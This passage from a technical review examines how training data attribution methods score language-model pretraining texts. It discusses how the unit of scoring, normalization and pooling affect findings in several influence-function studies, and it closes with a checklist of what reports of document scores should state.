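The LDS also depends on the unit the experimenter removes. If the random subsets leave out individual sequences, a high LDS shows that the sequence scores add up across the training set. It doesn't show that the scores of one biography's ten chunks add up, because a random half of the sequences rarely leaves out all ten. A test of document scores would have to include or leave out each document as a whole.

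### Retraining without the evidence

A fact-retrieval test doesn't check whether the model learned the fact from the texts labeled as correct. Sindlinger and colleagues designed their November 2026 study to check this. They trained pairs of models, one on the full corpus and the other on a copy without the sentences they could identify as showing the fact or grammatical pattern being tested. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, then checked whether influence scores ranked the removed sentences highly.

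The models used GPT-2's architecture and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Sindlinger and colleagues tested them on four grammatical patterns, using pairs of sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. For words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation, removing the relevant sentences lowered the largest model's accuracy from 86 to 54 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

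Facts were much harder to isolate. A model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia answered 20.5 percent of the 3,221 facts that had enough support in the corpus, and its reduced counterpart answered 17.3 percent. The first model answered only 261 that the second did not. The reduced models could apparently still predict many answers from other sentences.

Sindlinger and colleagues scored a sample of 5 million sentences with three influence methods: the cosine of compressed gradients, TrackStar, and K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction. They ranked the sentences by the difference between their influence on the correct test sentence and on the incorrect one. They then measured Precision@10, the share of the top ten that showed the property.

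| Property | Best Precision@10 of an influence method |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars" (quantifiers after "there") | 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words that need a negation | up to 51% |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 30% |
| Facts, mixed web and public-domain corpus | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

K-FAC did best on the grammatical patterns, and TrackStar did best on the facts. BM25 was perfect at finding sentences with reflexives and tied with the best influence method on questions, but it did worse on everything else.

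Precision on facts was low even though the units were sentences, which contain few irrelevant tokens. Dilution therefore can't be the whole reason that gradient methods miss the texts stating a fact, and better rules for combining token scores won't solve the problem alone. The test was strict, though, because a sentence counted as correct only if it mentioned both names in the fact.

Sentences also differ in length, and normalization favored very short texts, as it usually does. Of the sentences K-FAC ranked in the top ten for the Wikipedia facts, 66 percent mentioned only one of the two names, and 19 percent mentioned both. About 22 percent had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to unit normalization. They normalized the scores of all three methods, so the study doesn't show whether unnormalized scores would have done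 better.

BM25's poor result on facts comes partly from the ranking by differences. Subtracting BM25's score for "Paris is in Germany" from its score for "Paris is in France" cancels every shared word and leaves only "France" against "Germany", so any sentence that mentions France ranks highly. BM25 improved substantially when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct sentence alone. The influence methods did about equally well either way on facts, but needed the difference for reflexives and for words that require a negation. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the differences between properties may come from randomness in training.

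### How much normalization changes a ranking

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared attribution methods with each other instead of with a correct answer. They fine-tuned seven language models on each of five datasets and applied twelve methods to 1,000 documents for each pair of model and dataset. The methods included dot products of raw gradients and of unit-normalized gradients.

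They measured agreement in three ways. The first compares which documents each method's vectors place close together. The second is the rank correlation between two full rankings for the same query. The third is how often one method's scores predict which of two random documents the other method ranks higher.

Gradient-based methods, including the raw and normalized versions, agreed closely on the first and third measures, but agreement between full rankings was only moderate. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods of the same type are partly interchangeable, and that one may replace another despite a low rank correlation when a task needs only pairwise comparisons.

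Raw and normalized gradients necessarily agree on the order of some document pairs, because dividing a score by the document's gradient length never changes its sign. If positive and negative scores are equally common, half of all random pairs contain one of each, and both versions rank those pairs the same way. If they agreed on only half of the remaining pairs, they would still agree on 75 percent overall. In the study, only methods of the same type consistently exceeded 75 percent, but for raw and normalized gradients, a figure slightly above that level would be little evidence that they agree on the order of the helpful documents.

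Switching between raw and normalized scores should therefore not change conclusions about whether documents help or hurt, but it may change conclusions about the top ten or about how far down the list the answer appears. The two scores could also disagree more on pretraining data, because Schoenegger and Roth used only fine-tuning datasets, and web pages and books vary far more in length.

### Concentration in the study of Grosse and colleagues

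Grosse and colleagues used only 512-token sequences, so summing and averaging token influence give the same ranking, and differences in length cannot explain any of their results. But their results are for sequences, and some would change for whole documents.

One such result is that the top 1 percent of sequences held 12 to 52 percent of positive influence. Suppose a corpus contains 500 notes of one chunk each and five books of 100 chunks each, and every chunk has the same positive score. The top 1 percent of chunks then holds 1 percent of the influence. If we sum the scores by document, the five books are the top 1 percent of the 505 documents and hold 50 percent. If we average them, all documents tie and the top 1 percent again holds 1 percent. Such a share is meaningful only if the unit and the rule for combining scores are also given.

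The share also leaves out negative scores, which Grosse and colleagues warn makes it a crude measure. Suppose one sequence in a hundred has a score of 13, and the other 99 have random scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The positive random scores add up to about 39, so the top 1 percent holds 25 percent of the positive influence. But the random scores cancel on average, so that one sequence accounts for all of the expected net influence. Grosse and colleagues therefore suspect that their figures understate how concentrated influence is.

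They also found that the highest scores roughly follow a power law, in which very large values are rare but not as rare as in a normal distribution. For three of their queries, the fitted curve was so heavy-tailed that its standard deviation was infinite. A search through only part of the corpus may therefore miss the few sequences that matter most. This finding applies to unnormalized scores. A cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so its standard deviation is always finite. If large gradients produced some of the extreme scores, a normalized ranking of the same sequences would look less concentrated.

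Their conclusion that no single sequence explains a completion is safer, since even 1 percent of 5 million sequences is 50,000. But it may not extend to long documents. No sequence in their plots had an influence above 1, but a book of 77,000 tokens fills about 150 sequences. If these averaged 0.007 each, the book's total influence would exceed 1.

Grosse and colleagues found that a training sequence has almost no influence if the words related to the completion come before the words related to the prompt. This finding should hold under most rules for combining scores, because reversing the phrases barely changes a text's length. However, splitting the text between the two phrases might have a similar effect to reversing them, because the model would no longer see the first phrase when it predicts the second.

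Larger models also draw on texts with more abstract connections to the query. In one query, an AI assistant rejects a proposed trade between helpfulness and harmlessness. The 810-million-parameter model's example shared the phrase "race to the bottom" with the completion and had an influence of 0.681. The 52-billion-parameter model's example discussed how to design the goals of an AI agent, and its influence was only 0.126. The size of a score is evidently a poor guide to how relevant a text will seem to a reader. Chang and colleagues found a related trend with normalized scores and smaller models. As models got larger and were trained for longer, TrackStar gave higher ranks to passages stating the fact.

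### Reasoning and facts in the study of Ruis and colleagues

Ruis and colleagues studied whether language models solve simple mathematics problems by recalling answers or by applying procedures. They used two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and wrote 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each. They then ranked 5 million pieces of pretraining text by their EK-FAC influence on the models' answers. They call these pieces documents, but each has exactly 512 tokens, a length they chose because longer pieces usually cover several topics and are hard to interpret.

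They divide each score by the information content of the completion, which is its negative log-probability in nats. A completion with a probability of 0.05 contains about 3 nats. This number is the same for every document, so dividing by it doesn't change the ranking for a query. It does affect comparisons between queries, including one of their main findings, that individual documents usually have less influence per nat on reasoning than on factual answers.

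Suppose a document scores 0.30 on a factual answer of 3 nats and 0.50 on a worked solution of 10 nats. The document raises the log-probability of the worked solution more, but it has twice as much influence per nat on the factual answer (0.10 against 0.05). Dividing by the answer's information in nats is reasonable because worked solutions are longer and give a document more to influence. However, a finding about influence per nat might not hold for influence on the whole answer.

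Ruis and colleagues used these unnormalized scores for their quantitative findings. For the qualitative findings, they divided each score by the length of the document's gradient to remove some of the noise, then ranked the documents again. The most influential documents in the first analysis may therefore not be the ones whose text they describe in the second. A reader can't combine the two analyses to work out, for example, what share of the influence comes from documents containing the answer.

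The finding that a document tends to have similar influence on questions of the same type looks fairly robust. For the larger model, Ruis and colleagues compared document scores across 20 questions about the slope of a line. In 138 of the 190 pairs of questions, the scores had a higher correlation than for any pairing of a slope question with a question of another type. Large document gradients can't explain this on their own, because the same documents had the same gradients for the factual questions, where the average correlation was only 0.03. Normalization would change the exact correlations by giving less weight to documents with large gradients. For linear equations, only 34 of 190 pairs passed the same check, and Ruis and colleagues attribute those correlations mainly to superficial similarities.

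The finding about answers depends more on the rule. Ruis and colleagues searched the 500 highest-ranked documents for each question, the top 0.01 percent. They found the answer for 55 percent of the smaller model's factual questions and 30 percent of the larger model's. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4 percent and zero. These percentages come from the normalized ranking. Without normalization, some answers would probably drop out of the top 500, since unnormalized scores did so badly on C4, and others might enter. The contrast between factual and reasoning questions is more reliable than either percentage because both groups went through the same procedure. The gap between the two models is weaker evidence because the larger model's factual questions were more obscure.

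Pooling the pieces into whole documents could raise or lower the percentages. Under the maximum, they couldn't fall, because the top 500 pieces belong to at most 500 documents, all of which would rank in the top 500. Under a mean, a long article with the answer in only one piece could drop far down the list. Under a sum, long documents with many small scores could outrank the one containing the answer.

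The influential documents for slope questions often showed how to compute a slope, in code or in a formula. Such a document appeared in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. Since the pieces were equally long and the scores were normalized, neither text length nor gradient size explains the result. If whole documents were scored, averaging over a long code file could hide the influence of a ten-line function. Code was also more common than expected among the most influential documents for reasoning, both helpful and harmful. Code therefore strongly affects these answers, but adding more of it would not necessarily help.

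The weakest finding is that, for the larger model, the top documents held a slightly larger share of the influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones. The reasoning question with the most concentrated influence asked for the slope of a line through two points, and its top document was a table of times for a lunar eclipse seen from the Pacific island of Rawaki in 1946. Ruis and colleagues suspect noise. Normalizing the scores, or filtering out documents whose influence comes from very few tokens, might well remove the eclipse table and change the result.

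The rankings also differed greatly between the models. For 36 questions with the same prompt, the average correlation between the two models' document scores was only 0.02, although both models had trained on the same data. Differences in the models' answers explain some of this, but the correlation was still 0.19 for the question about the capital of Belgium, which both models answered in the same words. A document ranking for one model may therefore not apply to another.

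### What a report of document scores should state

Much of this uncertainty would disappear if papers described their scores more fully. A report should state:

- what received a score (a sentence, a chunk or a whole document), how much the lengths vary, and where the software cut long texts
- which loss the gradients come from, and whether training weighted tokens or examples equally
- how token and chunk scores became document scores, including the number of tokens or chunks in any top-k average
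- whether normalization came before or after pooling, and whether every claim uses the same ranking
- any division that affects comparisons between queries, such as influence per nat
- the exact model, the number of candidate texts, and the share of the training data they cover
- how the lengths of the top-ranked documents compare with those in the whole corpus
- for removal tests, the number of tokens deleted, the result for random documents of the same lengths, and the number of retraining runs
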